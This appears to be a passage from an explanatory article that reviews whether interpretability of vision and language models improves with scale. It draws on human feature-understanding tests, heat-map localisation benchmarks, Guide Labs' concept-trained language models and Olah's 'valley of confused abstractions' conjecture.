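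The advantage differs between models, so it can affect comparisons between them. In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But ResNet-50 was 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 was 27 points above its own, so measuring from the baselines reverses the ranking. The automated judge does the same task with the same kinds of examples, so its rankings may have the same problem.

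Colin and colleagues therefore designed two other tests. In one, participants saw examples of what activates a feature and clicked on the place in a new image where they expected it to respond. In the other, they described the feature in their own words, and the researchers measured how well different people's descriptions agreed. The features came from sparse autoencoders, not from single units. The researchers analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people:

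| Model | Training data | Features in the dictionary | Location score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labeled images | 3,840 | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | labeled images | 7,680 | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| CLIP | images with text | 7,680 | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 7,680 | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 7,680 | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 7,680 | 71.0 | 0.433 |

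Only the first two rows compare sizes. The larger model, ViT-B, did better on both measures, but one pair of models can't establish a trend. Among the models in this group, training mattered more than size. The last five are all about the same size, but their location scores span 15 points, while ViT-S and ViT-B differ by about 6.

The scores had no significant correlation with accuracy on three vision tasks, although with six models only a very strong correlation would have been significant. The scores did correlate noticeably with how concentrated a feature's response is. Features that respond to a small area of the image were easier to locate and describe than features that respond to much of the scene.

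People also judged their own understanding poorly. They were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, but they located those features least accurately. Asking people whether a network seems interpretable therefore can't replace testing how well they understand it.

### Heat maps and masks

Another kind of test, which needs no participants, compares a heat map of the pixels that influenced a decision with a mask outlining the relevant object. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) did this for 11 models from three families (ResNets, DenseNets and vision transformers). They used five heat-map methods and three sets of images: pets, chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, and chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung (pneumothorax).

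If a mask covers 9,000 pixels, their main score is the share of the 9,000 highest-rated pixels that lie inside it. The table gives this score for two of the methods. Grad-CAM shows which regions drive the last layers toward the answer, and feature permutation swaps patches between images to see how the output changes. For ResNets and DenseNets, the number in the name is the number of layers:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Pets, Grad-CAM | COVID-19, feature permutation |
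|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 36.8% | 34.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 21.3 | 36.0% | 34.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 37.3% | 27.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 41.1% | 30.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.9 | 38.3% | 33.6% |
| DenseNet-169 | 12.5 | 40.6% | 37.7% |
| DenseNet-201 | 18.1 | 36.8% | 34.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.5 | 31.3% | 30.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | 302.8 | 31.5% | 29.0% |

(Two further models, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 with different training, are not in the table.)

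The deepest ResNet scored best in its family on pets but not on COVID-19. DenseNet-201 has about six times as many layers as ResNet-34 and slightly fewer parameters, but their scores are almost the same.

Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 statistical tests for an effect of model size, one for each combination of family, image set, method and measure. They found no significant difference in 48 of them. The largest model was best in 11, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the other 31. Most of the differences were small or negligible.

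However, many of the heat maps were hardly better than chance, which left little room for size to matter. If the pixels were ranked at random, the average score would be roughly the share of the image that the mask covers:

| Images | Random ranking | Actual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | about 30% | 29–46% |
| COVID-19 | about 18% | 20–38% |
| Pneumothorax | about 1.4% | 1–3% |

A second measure, which considers evidence both for and against the answer, also stayed close to its chance level for three of the five methods.

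The pneumothorax results also show why a poor match with the mask doesn't always mean a poor explanation. The models distinguished healthy from collapsed lungs fairly well, but their heat maps almost entirely missed the areas doctors had marked. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the models may rely on other cues in the X-rays. If so, a heat map that correctly showed those cues would still get a low score. The masks were also very small, so a heat map that was slightly misplaced could lose most of its score.

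### Language models trained on labeled concepts

None of these image models was trained to be interpretable. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that scale does help when language models are trained for interpretability. The accompanying technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), describes the method and the measurements.

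The company first labeled its training text with a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". Just before the output, a module in each model splits the model's internal state into three parts: the labeled concepts, other concepts discovered during training, and a remainder. The score of every possible next token is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. If a token scores 10, with 6 from labeled concepts, 3 from discovered ones and 1 from the remainder, concepts account for 90% of the score.

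Madsen and colleagues measured four properties:

- **Detection:** how accurately the module recognizes the labeled concepts in a passage.
- **Separation:** how little the labeled and discovered parts duplicate each other.
- **Contribution:** how much of the output comes from concepts and not from the remainder.
- **Meaning:** how well the words that a concept makes more likely match its human label, on a scale from 1 to 5.

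All four improved as the company used more computation for training. To separate the effects of model size and data, the researchers fitted each measure m to the formula

m(P, D) = e ± (A_P/P^α + A_D/D^β)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The measure would approach e if both grew without limit, and the other constants are fitted. The sign is plus for measures where lower is better and minus for the others.

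Larger models were better at detection and separation, while more data mainly improved meaning. In one of the two model families, the exponents for meaning were 0.022 for parameters and 0.346 for data, so ten times as much data shrinks the data term by 55%, but ten times as many parameters shrink the parameter term by only 5%. With a fixed training budget, a company has to choose between a larger model and more data, so it can't get the best result on all four measures.

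The formula explained 62% to 94% of the variance between models, compared with 49% to 75% for a simpler one based only on total computation. But it was less successful at predicting the scores of the company's largest model, Steerling-8B, from those of smaller models. For separation, where lower is better, it predicted 0.62 and the actual value was 1.55. Guide Labs says the model did better than predicted on this measure, but that is true only when compared with the simpler formula's prediction of 2.16. The predictions for the other three measures were much closer.

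Guide Labs is evaluating its own training method, using measures it chose. The training directly rewards the first three properties, and larger models usually get better at whatever their training rewards, so those improvements aren't very surprising. The fourth is stronger evidence because the training doesn't directly reward it, but an AI system, rather than people, rated the matches. Steerling-8B scored 3.77 out of 5.

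The smallest models may also exaggerate the trend. The library is the same size for every model, so the concept module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B. The module explains only the last step, from concepts to words. In a larger model, it may still be harder to explain how the rest of the network arrives at those concepts.

### The valley of confused abstractions

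Chris Olah's conjecture from the first section is that interpretability falls, rises and then falls again as models become more capable. The first dip is known as the valley of confused abstractions. In a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah says that the graph dates from a talk in about 2017 and was only ever "a vague intuition". The comment gives these informal examples, from weakest to strongest:

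1. A digit classifier with no hidden layer is easy to understand.
2. One with a single hidden layer is very hard to understand.
3. Large convolutional networks for digits or other small images are perhaps slightly easier.
4. AlexNet is noticeably easier and has quite a few units that people can interpret.
5. InceptionV1 is easier still.

Olah's original explanation was that weak models can't express the right concepts. The comment adds that these models may overfit or rely more on superposition, and that the pattern may be specific to image models. Olah suspects a mixture of these explanations.

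Neel Nanda doubts that the curve applies to language. Olah agrees that language is different and thinks superposition is the main factor there. Another commenter suggests that text suits clean, logical algorithms because it comes in separate symbols, while an image model first has to turn pixels into something meaningful. The tidy algorithms in small modular-addition networks fit that idea.

The experiments with people can't settle the question for images because the smallest model in the 2023 comparison, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), is the last one on Olah's list. From that model on, the human scores are flat or slightly lower, and the automated scores fall as accuracy rises. That could mean that image models are past the peak, or that there is no peak. To find out, someone would have to give people the same test on all five of Olah's examples.

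For language models, the available results show interpretability improving with size, with no dip, but they come from special cases. Guide Labs trained its models specifically to be interpretable. Widening the ordinary dense version of the five-layer story models from the section on sparse weights made its neurons easier to describe, but all of those models were small.

Another comment suggests that the curve might describe the total amount of a model's ability that people can explain, rather than the share. People may understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it doesn't do much. With a larger model, both the amount people understand and the amount they don't could be greater.

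### Clearer parts and longer lists

These scores and explanation size can move in different directions because the tests measure how well people understand an average part, while explanation size counts the parts. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, ViT-B's dictionary has twice as many features as ViT-S's, so a full list of them is twice as long. Yet people located ViT-B's features more accurately, scoring 86 compared with 80 for ViT-S. The other four models have dictionaries the same length as ViT-B's, but people scored between 71 and 80 on them.

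The doubling results from the researchers' decision to give every dictionary ten times as many features as the model has dimensions. The scores can't correct for that decision, because participants saw only one feature at a time. Most of these models divide an image into 196 patches, each with up to 38 active features, which makes up to 7,448 activations in total. A person could understand every one of those features and still be unable to predict what the network will do with the image.
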